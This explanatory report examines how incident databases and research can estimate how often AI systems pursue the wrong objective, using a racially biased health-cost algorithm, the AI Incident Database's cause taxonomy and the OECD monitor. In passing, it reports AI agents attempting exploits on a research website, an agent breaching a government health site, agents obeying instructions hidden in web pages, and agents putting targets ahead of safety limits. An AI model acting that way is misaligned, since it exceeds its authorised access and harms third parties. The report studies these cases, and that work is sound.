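# How often deployed AI systems pursue the wrong objective: what incident databases can and cannot show

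## What counts as an objective mismatch, and what a frequency estimate needs

Hospitals, banks, police forces and software companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank patients, score borrowers, match faces and answer questions. Some failures of these systems are *objective mismatches*, in which the system competently pursues or follows something other than what its designers, operators or users wanted. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the system has inner wishes, so even a simple statistical formula can qualify.

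Attempts to estimate how common such failures are usually start with an incident database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm, though some databases also include events that nearly caused harm. Counting incidents is not enough to estimate a frequency, and one well-documented case illustrates most of the reasons.

### The health-cost case

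American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

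The health systems wanted to rank patients by medical need, but the developers had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs over the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims and no data on race. Cost seemed a reasonable substitute for need because sicker patients cost more on average, insurance claims record costs well, and there is no single precise measure of health. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later study that returns to the case, describes future spending as a frequent target for such tools.

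The software predicted cost well. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so a check against the software's own target would have turned up little. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme (the 97th percentile), Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues found this gap because they had access that outsiders rarely get. They had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, together with health records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attributed to barriers to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients.

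To test the cause directly, the researchers trained new predictors on the same data by the same method and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

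Tools of this class score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* gives an estimate of 100 million for one product, Impact Pro. Both figures count everyone the software reaches, whether or not it harmed them.

Obermeyer and colleagues measure the software against its stated goal of identifying complex health needs, and by that standard the mismatch is clear. They grant that the choice was defensible. One could object that there was no mismatch, since the programmes exist partly to save money and a buyer who cared only about savings got roughly the right tool. When an incident report doesn't state the system's goal, whoever classifies the incident has to guess it.

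### Misspecification and goal misgeneralization

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, separate three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they build into the system, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's behaviour. In the health-cost case, the ideal objective was medical need and the design objective was next year's spending. The software's behaviour closely followed the design objective, so the mismatch was between the ideal and design objectives. This is *misspecification*, an objective mismatch that arises because the stated goal, proxy, reward or instruction failed to capture what people wanted.

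Instructions given after training can also misspecify the objective. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that follow the letter of a request but violate its spirit, for instance by putting a performance target ahead of legal or safety limits.

In *goal misgeneralization*, the training goal was adequate, but the system learned a different one, which shows in new conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward had been correct, but going to that spot had earned the same reward in training as collecting the coin, and the agent had learned to go to the spot. Similarly, developers might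 train health-care software on true medical need, in a population where need and spending rise and fall together. The software could learn to track spending instead, and the fault would surface only at a hospital whose patients have unequal access to care. To a patient or doctor there, it would look the same as the misspecification that actually occurred.

Telling the two apart therefore requires knowing how a system was trained, and sometimes even that is not enough. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Its training may have included few harmful requests, so it learned to be informative even when a request was harmful, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such answers, in which case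 the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings were noisy, but the question was not settled. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can occur in one system.

The technical literature offers more impressions than measurements of how common each form is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls failures from flawed specifications very common and cites examples from many types of system. These examples show that the failure can happen in many places, but without a denominator they cannot show how often it does. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems at the time, although researchers had observed it in narrow ones. Shah and colleagues say that they built many of their examples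 on purpose, and that these reveal little about how likely the failure is in practice.

### Misuse, security breaches and lack of capability

Three other kinds of failure need to stay out of the count.

In misuse, a person directs the system towards a harmful end and the system complies. For example, when a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money, the software does what the fraudster intends.

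An intruder causes a security breach. If someone had broken into the hospital's network and altered the risk scores, patients would have lost places, but not because of a fault in what the software predicted.

When a system lacks capability, it has the right objective but fails to achieve it. Facial recognition that performs worse on women and on Black people, a problem Obermeyer and colleagues mention in passing, still has the right objective, which is to match faces.

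Mismatch and incapacity need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better model of the world helps a system that plans make fewer clumsy errors, but if its objective is wrong, it also helps the system pursue the wrong goal more competently. Greater accuracy would not have fixed the health-cost software either, though it is a much simpler case. The software already forecast costs well, but an accurate forecast of cost necessarily understated the needs of patients on whom less money is spent.

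The other lines are harder to draw. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* counts it as goal misalignment when an agent carries out a harmful request to satisfy its user, but another coder would call this misuse. When an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page, that is a security breach, and the agent is also following an objective its user never gave it. Two careful people could therefore count different numbers of mismatches in the same hundred incidents without either making a mistake.

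### Share and rate

The frequency of objective mismatches can be expressed as a share or a rate. The *share* is the fraction of failures that are objective mismatches. The *rate* is the number of objective mismatches per unit of *exposure*, meaning an opportunity for failure, such as a decision, session, user or mile driven.

The share of failures that are objective mismatches can change even when the rate of mismatches per decision does not. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and fails in 1,000 of them, and 50 of those failures are objective mismatches. The share is 5 percent and the rate is 50 per million decisions. Engineers then fix 900 of the other failures and none of the mismatches. The share rises to 50 percent because only 100 failures remain, but the rate is still 50 per million. Someone who saw only the share could think the system had become ten times worse, although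 its total failures had fallen by 90 percent.

Estimating the share of incidents caused by a wrong objective requires reliable *cause labels*, in which an annotator states why a system failed, as distinct from what harm resulted. Estimating a rate also requires a count of how often people used the system, and the choice of unit for that count can greatly change the estimate.

The health-cost case makes a good exercise. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection in which they swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the gap in health closed. The Black share of automatic selections rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, which means that about 29 of every 100 automatic selections would have gone to someone else. Since only about 3 in 100 patients score that high, the same result comes to roughly 9 missed patients per 1,000 scored. Counted by product,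 the rate is one out of one, because every score the software produced was a forecast of cost. All three figures follow from the same finding. (They also rest on a simulation that measures health by the number of chronic conditions, and automatic selection was not the only route into the programme.)

### From failures to recorded incidents

Incident databases hold only the failures that someone noticed and reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes at least three quantities: how much people use AI systems, how often each use does harm, and how readily incidents come to be observed and reported. As an equation:

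**recorded incidents = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability**

The *reporting probability* is the chance that a failure which occurred gets noticed, disclosed and entered in a given source.

A trend in the records reveals little on its own. In a hypothetical year with 100 million uses, one failure per 100,000 uses, and a 1 percent chance that a failure is reported, there are 1,000 failures and 10 records. If there are 100 records the next year, any one of three changes could explain the increase with everything else unchanged. Use could have grown to a billion, the failure rate could have risen to one in 10,000 uses, or the share of failures reported could have risen to 10 percent, perhaps because journalists took an interest. A combination of changes could also explain it. If use grew twentyfold while the failure rate halved, the records would still rise tenfold, even though each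 use had become safer.

The identity also gives the failure rate as the number of records divided by the product of exposure and reporting probability. For most AI systems, neither exposure nor reporting probability is public. Estimating the rate of objective mismatches also requires the share of failures that are mismatches, because that rate is the overall failure rate multiplied by this share.

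The reporting probability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate because it is itself a product of several probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to exist and survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. If each filter let through half of what reached it, fewer than 2 percent of failures would enter the database.

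The filters also favor some failures over others. According to Mengesha and colleagues, acute, dramatic harms to vocal victims are much more likely to be included than slow, diffuse ones. The health-cost software caused the slow, diffuse kind. Patients it passed over had no way of knowing, and it did well on the usual accuracy checks. Some of these failures may become easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports a method that picks out the less biased target from 1,024 patient records, though someone with access to such records still has to look.

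Uneven reporting distorts the share as well as the rate. If 200 of 1,000 failures are objective mismatches, the true share is 20 percent. But if 1 percent of the mismatches and 5 percent of the other failures reach the database, it will hold 2 mismatches and 40 other failures, and the recorded share will be just under 5 percent. Perfect cause labels would not correct this. Whether mismatches in general are harder to notice than other failures is an empirical question, but the health-cost case gives some reason to suspect that misspecified proxies are harder to notice when they perform well by their own measure.

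Even a failure that passes every filter may leave little evidence in a database. The health-cost algorithm scored millions of patients, but the AI Incident Database has a single entry for the case, *Incident 124*, with seven press reports attached. The entry's date matches the study's publication, and its machine-assigned label classifies the harm as unfair discrimination without indicating the cause.

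No single kind of evidence supplies every term of the identity.

| Kind of evidence | What it can supply | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Edited incident databases | Recorded incidents, some with cause labels | Exposure, reporting probability |
| Automated news monitoring | Recorded incidents in larger numbers | Exposure, reporting probability, technical causes |
| Academic recoding of incidents | Shares by cause among recorded incidents | Exposure, failures that nobody recorded |
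| Exposure estimates from surveys and usage figures | Exposure | Failures |
| Company disclosures | Failures found internally, sometimes with exposure | Outside checks, failures the company kept private |
| Logs of real use | Failure rate within the sample, from failures and uses together | Uses outside the sample, certainty about what the user wanted |
| Mandatory reporting | Recorded incidents with a higher reporting probability | Causes, events below the legal threshold, often exposure |

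## How the AI Incident Database assigns technical causes

Estimating what share of failures are objective mismatches requires labeling failures by cause. At the AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, editors first decide what counts as an incident. Annotators then label some incidents with technical causes, which they usually infer from press reports.

### From press report to incident

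Anyone can submit a report, which may be a news article, a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge the causal role, they ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause, and the editors don't rule on whether the allegation is true.

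Near harm has a narrow meaning here. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the incident counts as near harm because something outside the system prevented an injury. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, or if a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on.

Editors file risks that have not yet led to a known event as "issues", which are close to what the OECD calls hazards. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of issues that built up in the two years after the database's launch because they did not qualify as incidents. Under the current guide, a study that finds a statistical disparity but no identifiable events is an issue. This could matter for objective mismatches, because a misspecified proxy may well come to light through such a study.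 The health-cost algorithm has an incident entry, but a similar finding about a less famous product might not get one.

Once a report qualifies, an editor attaches it to an existing incident or creates a new one with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the developer, deployer, harmed parties and system. Editors normally add a later lawsuit or investigation to the original entry. Incidents therefore vary widely in size. One entry from 2026 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake, while another covers a single robotaxi that drove into a flooded road.

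In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page was 1828. The number of distinct incidents may be a little lower, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. Additions have sped up. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new numbers in the three months to the end of January 2026. Atherton counted 148 for May to July, and the numbering had advanced by another 210 by mid-November.

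Atherton warns against reading such figures as the frequency of harm, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The May to July batch, for example, has a large cluster from Kosovo because reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. The criteria for inclusion also change as the AI Incident Database adds to its rules for accepting or rejecting reports.

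### The cases editors find hardest

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed the database when it held just over 750 incidents and described the cases that editors found most difficult.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component entered the process or when the harm stopped, and an editor could justify creating either a single entry or one for every family. Other failures repeat, since a translation model or a driver-assistance system can fail many people in nearly the same way, and the available reports often lack the technical details needed to tell the events apart.

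Harm to society is even harder to record, because it may not be visible in any one person. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more election-fraud content to the users who most doubted the election's legitimacy. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear whether these users were directly harmed.

The last difficulty is missing information, which affects cause labels most. Outsiders rarely know which model a system used or how its operator configured it. Developers know more, but their logs may be incomplete or lost, so Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even where the law requires reporting. Two entries from November 2026 show how little information an editor may have. After an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall, the city said in its notice that the cause was unknown. After AI agents attempted exploits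 on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during another company's safety tests, Epoch did not name the models in its report because it had not verified which ones were involved.

### The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor proposed a way to label causes despite these gaps. Their Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, published in 2023, has three sets of labels. Goals are the tasks the system was deployed to do, such as translation or face recognition. Methods are the techniques it uses, such as a type of neural network. Failure causes are the technical reasons for the harm.

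An annotator works from the facts that reports usually state towards those they usually omit:

1. Read the reports and label the system's goal, which is nearly always plain from the text.
2. Retrieve past incidents with the same goal, along with the methods that annotators assigned to them.
3. Gather what specialists know about systems of this kind.
4. Choose the likely methods from the reports, the goal, the past labels and the specialist knowledge.
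5. Search the past incidents again, this time by method.
6. Choose the likely failure causes from all of this, including the causes that annotators assigned to similar incidents.

The annotator marks each label "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning probable. Each label also comes with a supporting passage from a report, and annotators can add comments explaining their reasoning. If no existing label fits, the annotator can create one. Pittaras and McGregor estimate that labeling takes 20 to 30 minutes for an incident that needs new labels and about three to five minutes for one that doesn't.

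A "goal" in this taxonomy is the task people wanted done. The taxonomy has no separate labels for the objective developers trained the system on. For the health-cost software, the goal would be something like finding patients who need extra care. To record that the software actually predicted spending, an annotator would have to choose or create a failure cause that describes this.

### Incident 72: a mistranslated greeting

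In 2017 a Palestinian construction worker at a West Bank settlement posted a photo on Facebook of himself with a bulldozer and wrote "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, according to The Alternative Daily's *This Man Was Arrested For Posting 'Good Morning' On Facebook* (2017), one of 26 reports in the database's entry on the incident. Police released him a few hours later, and Facebook apologised.

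Pittaras and McGregor use this incident as their worked example. The reports describe a faulty translation, so the goal is labeled "translation". A search for that goal brings up incident 59, in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and incident 216, in which a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. Specialists add what they know about the design of translation models, their poor performance on languages with little training text, and the biases they learn from data.

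One report mentions that Facebook had announced a move to neural machine translation, and the annotator labeled the methods "neural network" and "distributional learning" (roughly, learning what words mean from the contexts they appear in). The annotator labeled the failure causes "distributional bias" and "limited training data". One passage the annotator selected calls Arabic particularly difficult for translation software because it has so many dialects.

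The goal and the neural network come almost directly from press reports, but the causes have to be inferred from limited evidence. The passages describe the difficulty of Arabic in general and contain nothing about Facebook's training data. The Alternative Daily also reports a more specific explanation from Arabic speakers, who said that the transliteration Facebook used was not a real Arabic word but could look like the verb "to hurt". The system may therefore have mishandled an unusual form of a word. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders cannot choose between them. The taxonomy leaves out the decision to arrest a man over a post that no Arabic speaker had checked, since that is not a technical cause.

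By the definitions in this report, incident 72 is a lack of capability, because the software was meant to translate and translated badly. One could argue that any such system pursues a proxy, since it learns from the most common uses of words and not from what a particular writer means. If that counted as an objective mismatch, so would nearly every error by a system that learns from data, and the term would no longer distinguish one kind of error from another.

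The entry also doesn't show how often such errors happen. The Alternative Daily reported that Facebook translated two billion pieces of text a day, while Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated “Good morning” as “Attack them”* gave Facebook's own figure as about 4.5 billion posts a day. Most mistranslations presumably have no consequences that a newspaper would report.

### What the label counts show

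The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the five most frequent failure causes marked known and the five most frequent marked potential. In a copy from July 2026, generalization failure is the most frequent known cause, with 68 incidents. The fifth cause's count on each list is also an upper limit for every cause left off that list.

| Failure cause | Incidents, known | Incidents, potential |
|---|---|---|
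| Generalization failure | 68 | 24 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | at most 15 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | at most 15 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | 25 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | at most 15 |
| Limited dataset | at most 36 | 26 |
| Incomplete data attribute capture | at most 36 | 20 |
| Underfitting | at most 36 | 15 |
| Any other label | at most 36 | at most 15 |

These counts overlap because one incident can have several causes, so percentages based on them would add up to more than 100. Pittaras and McGregor assigned an average of 3.78 causes per incident in their first batch. They give the example of a system with distributional bias that nobody can properly diagnose because the model also lacks transparency.

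No label in the table refers to a wrong objective. Any label outside the table that does can be listed as a known cause in at most 36 incidents. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels in 2024. If that total was the same in July 2026, 36 incidents would be 19 percent of it. If annotators had labelled more incidents by then, the maximum percentage would be lower. Including potential causes raises the maximum to 51 incidents, or 27 percent of 188.

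Dividing by the whole database instead would be a mistake, because most of its incidents probably had no GMF labels. The numbering had reached roughly 1,600 by July 2026, so this would lower the ceiling to about 2 percent. Many of the incidents were also misuse, which the taxonomy was not designed for. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton listed for May to July, 64 were in the groups for scams, political influence operations and synthetic sexual imagery.

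The ceiling of 19 percent applies to one label, but objective mismatches could be spread over several, including those in the table. "Distributional bias" would reasonably describe what the health-cost software did to Black patients, but it would not show that the developers had chosen the wrong target. "Generalization failure" could cover both goal misgeneralization and ordinary poor performance on unfamiliar inputs. The latter is probably more common here, since the most frequent known goal is autonomous driving (37 incidents) and the most frequent known technology is visual object detection (74).

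Other mismatches may have no cause label. Paeth and colleagues exclude harms without a technical failing from the taxonomy, among them some harms to society and malicious uses such as deepfakes. But a system with a misspecified objective can work as its developers built it. If YouTube's developers had trained the recommendation algorithm to maximise viewing time, for example, showing more videos about election fraud to people who doubted the election might count as a success by that measure. An annotator could reasonably conclude that nothing technical had failed.

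An older set of labels includes one that is closer to objective mismatch. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed an early taxonomy for the AI Incident Database that included the cause "specification", for behaviour that did not match the true intentions of the designer or operator. That is nearly the definition of an objective mismatch. CSET's later AI Harm Taxonomy mainly classifies the harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm that observers usually cannot see directly. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues found that it had been applied to 214 incidents.

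### How far to trust the labels

Pittaras and McGregor tested the GMF taxonomy on 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database at the time. The annotators, who were PhD-level researchers and engineers, marked 48.68 percent of the labels as known and 51.32 percent as potential. These figures include the goals, which are easy to establish, so they probably understate how uncertain the causes were. Going by the paper's averages, the annotators assigned about 304 labels, 156 of them potential. If all 49 or so goal labels were known, 61 percent of the labels for methods and causes were only potential.

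Using past labels adds a further risk, because an early guess can influence later labels. Imagine 100 incidents, half with cause A and half with cause B. Press reports identify the cause of ten incidents of each kind. For the other 80, annotators choose whichever label is more common among similar past incidents. If A is more common at the start, the database will list 90 incidents under A and 10 under B. This is an extreme case, since real annotators also use their own expertise, but the fewer technical details a report contains, the more they have to rely on precedent.

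Paeth and colleagues reply that uncertainty about incidents is unavoidable and that the taxonomy records it openly. Readers can check the passage and the annotator's reasoning behind a label, and can exclude every label marked "potential". Annotators can also upgrade or downgrade a label later. This addresses the problem of copying well. If annotators had marked the 80 copied labels in the imaginary database as "potential", the "known" labels alone would show the correct split of ten incidents of each kind.

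Shares calculated from the known labels are less reliable when some causes are harder to establish than others. Suppose 100 incidents are split evenly between causes A and B, and press reports give enough detail to establish the cause of ten A incidents but only one B incident. Even if all 11 labels were correct, they would put B's share at 9 percent instead of the true 50 percent.

The GMF counts of known causes seem to favor causes that outsiders can observe. The five most frequent include unsafe access and the generation of misinformation, which are often visible from outside. Limited data, missing attributes and underfitting (a model too simple for its data, or not trained enough) reach the top five only as potential causes, and an annotator would usually need to see inside the development process to confirm them. A wrong training objective is also hard to confirm from outside, so the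 known labels probably undercount it.

It is also unclear how often two annotators would choose the same cause. Pittaras and McGregor plan to treat disagreement as a sign that an incident is hard to diagnose, but their paper gives no rate of agreement. Repeated revisions to the definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate disagreements among CSET's annotators, who had the somewhat easier task of classifying harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares language models with expert reviewers at labelling incidents from the same database.

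Better evidence can turn a potential cause into a known one. An annotator labelling the health-cost case can cite researchers who had inside access to the algorithm. For incident 72, an annotator would need comparable access to Facebook's 2017 translation system.

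## How the OECD monitor counts incidents from the news

Human editors read each submission to the AI Incident Database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models for most of this work in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 entries, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. However, the monitor has no field for technical cause, and a single failure can produce several entries.

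### From news article to entry

The OECD calls an event an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Misuse that causes such harm counts as an incident even when the system works perfectly. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses as incidents, but the OECD would generally class them as hazards.

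The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that runs every day:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
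3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If an event enters as an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and further labels from three articles, which the pipeline picks from different outlets according to how highly each outlet ranks in its country.
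5. The pipeline finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

Each run of the monitor covers events from one to four days earlier. The OECD warns that articles published after this window are likely to be recorded as a separate event. An investigation into why a system failed usually takes longer than four days, so articles about its findings are more likely to create a second entry than to correct the first.

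An entry from 10 November 2026 illustrates the delay. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached the website of an Australian health department. The entry covers the government's decision to set up an AI regulator in response, but the model labelled it an incident because the breach had already happened. Someone counting incidents by month would count the breach in November, five months late, and would count it twice if the monitor already had an entry from June.

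The monitor's daily output is uncertain because the OECD's overview gives it as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another. The monitor's total rose from about 14,030 in a copy the OECD published in March 2026 to 18,935 in November, an average of about 21 entries a day.

### The change of method in November 2024

Before November 2024, the monitor used an older kind of classifier, which the OECD's *Event Registry data* describes in detail. In English-language articles, it looked for sentences containing a pair of named things, such as Tesla and Autopilot, and estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both.

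Before November 2024, the monitor also used a different definition of an incident or hazard: an unexpected or unintended event that resulted in harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance". A system that pursued the wrong objective without hurting anyone could have qualified. The current definition requires actual or plausible harm, but the event no longer has to be unexpected or unintended, so deliberate misuse fits more easily. This change could partly explain any increase in scams the monitor shows after November 2024.

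Event Registry tested the old classifier on 245 examples of incidents and 94 examples of other events chosen to resemble incidents. The classifier found 90 percent of the incidents, and 89 percent of the examples it flagged were correct. On daily news, the share of correct flags could have been much lower, because most AI news is not about incidents. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are incidents, and the classifier finds 18 of them but also flags 2 percent of the other 980. That adds about 20 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The actual false-alarm rate is unknown, and ordinary news is probably easier to reject than the test examples were. A second model, which labeled the type of harm, was less reliable and chose the right type only 57 percent of the time. The OECD's overview of the current method gives no accuracy figures.

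The OECD is now applying the current method to its older entries. This should make the labels consistent, but it may not recover events that the old classifier missed, including those reported only in other languages. Until this work is finished, a jump in the series around November 2024 could come from the change in method, and some of the jump could remain afterwards.

The categories may have changed again since. The overview lists three, but the model's explanations for recent entries also include "complementary information" and "beneficial use". "Beneficial use" does not appear in the explanations for a batch of entries from March 2026. One entry in that batch covers both deepfake scams in China and software that prevents fraud, and the model's explanation for classifying it as an incident was that the software had reduced harm. A category for beneficial use should prevent this mistake,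 but it would also mean that the monitor counted different things in March and November.

### What the monitor records and what the OECD proposes to ask

Most entries list the harm type, industry, affected groups, country, business function, the system's task and its level of autonomy. They also name the "AI principles" at stake, such as safety or privacy. None of these fields gives a technical cause. The principle "robustness and digital security", for example, appears on entries about a WhatsApp scam in Türkiye, a chatbot that deleted a professor's files, and Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

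The free-text explanation sometimes contains a clue to the cause, such as a statement that a system malfunctioned. But the model writes it to justify calling the event an incident or a hazard, so it need not mention the cause unless the cause affects that decision.

The OECD has also proposed a standard form for incident reports, which governments could use in mandatory or voluntary schemes. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, chosen from 88 possible criteria in four existing systems, including the monitor and the AI Incident Database.

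| Information | Monitor | Proposed framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm type | Yes | Mandatory |
| Severity | Shown in March 2026, not in November | Mandatory |
| Industry, country, affected groups | Yes | Optional |
| Business function, task, autonomy | Yes | Optional |
| How the system relates to the incident | Only in the free-text explanation | Mandatory |
| Link to the training data or model | No field | Optional |
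| Breadth of deployment | No field | Optional, in broad categories |
| Technical cause from a fixed list | No field | No field |
| Number of uses | No field | No field |

The mandatory question about how the system relates to the incident comes closest to identifying a cause. The person reporting can choose one or more of six answers: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. These answers would help separate misuse from other failures, but they would not show whether a system pursued the wrong objective. The health-cost software could be classified as a direct cause, because its scores decided who was selected. It could also be classified under human error, which includes mistakes by developers whose system works as intended but has unintended results.

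Two optional questions cover whether the incident is linked to the training data or to the model, with room for a short explanation. Someone who knew the health-cost case could write that the developers had trained the software to predict spending. Most people who report incidents won't know this kind of detail. Perset and colleagues suggest that authorities may want additional guidelines for collecting information about causes from people with privileged access.

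The framework has four categories for the scale of deployment: pilot, narrow (one company or city, for example), broad (one sector or country) and widespread (several sectors or countries). A tool that makes a thousand decisions a year across a country would fall into the same category as one that makes a billion. Exact usage counts would help, but they would still cover only systems that had an incident. Calculating a rate for AI systems in general also requires usage counts for systems that never appear in a report.

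### Shares of coverage

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 clusters by theme, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It also tracks each cluster's share of coverage over time. Some shares increase, some decline, and others rise and fall intermittently.

These clusters describe subjects in the news, so objective mismatches could be scattered across several of them. The health-cost software would presumably be grouped under health, and a recommendation algorithm that keeps teenagers online too long under child safety. Each would be grouped with failures that have different causes.

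Shares of coverage also depend on what journalists choose to write about. If 100 of 1,000 reports concern health one year, and the next year there are 500 more reports about deepfakes with other coverage unchanged, health's share falls from 10 percent to under 7 percent. This could happen even if the number of deepfakes stayed the same and journalists just wrote about more of them.

The OECD also compares incidents with all news about AI. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI-related events remained stable. According to the monitor's home page, the share has fallen. Either way, the rising count doesn't show that AI systems are failing more often per use.

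Dividing incidents by AI events can correct for growth in news coverage. If newspapers doubled their coverage of everything to do with AI, both counts might double, leaving the ratio unchanged. But this works only if coverage of incidents grows in step with coverage of product launches, investments and regulation. If a boom in investment news doubled the number of AI events from 1,000 to 2,000 while incidents rose from 20 to 30, the incident share would fall from 2 to 1.5 percent. The share is also not a failure rate, because the denominator measures news coverage rather than how much AI systems are used.

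### How 77 matches became three cases

Duplicates are a problem even for a simple count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, or failed to discourage it. Because the monitor limits each download to 100 results, they combined several downloads, filtered by country, type of system and type of harm. They found eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

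Removing duplicates and composite stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Composite stories are articles about a general pattern, such as the tendency of chatbots to respond badly to users in crisis. Many of the other matches reported acts of self-harm or the lawsuits that followed, which can generate news for months.

Duplicates inflated the total in this search, and they also exaggerated its growth because the number of matches per case rose from eight in 2024 to about 26 in 2025. Raw matches rose almost tenfold, while individual cases rose threefold. There were too few cases for even the threefold rise to be a reliable trend. The ratio of 26 matches per case doesn't apply to the whole monitor, because chatbot suicides attracted exceptional press attention and a minor failure may get only one article.

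The grouping step can also miss duplicates that appear on the same day. The OECD listed two hazards dated 12 September 2026 for what was essentially one piece of news, a call by the heads of leading AI companies to slow the development of advanced models.

Missing incidents, by contrast, make the count too low. When it launched the monitor, the OECD called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That may hold for totals, but percentages can still be misleading. If one widely reported chatbot failure creates 20 entries and a faulty hospital algorithm creates one, the chatbot failure will count 20 times as much in any percentage calculated from entries.

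### What the entries can support

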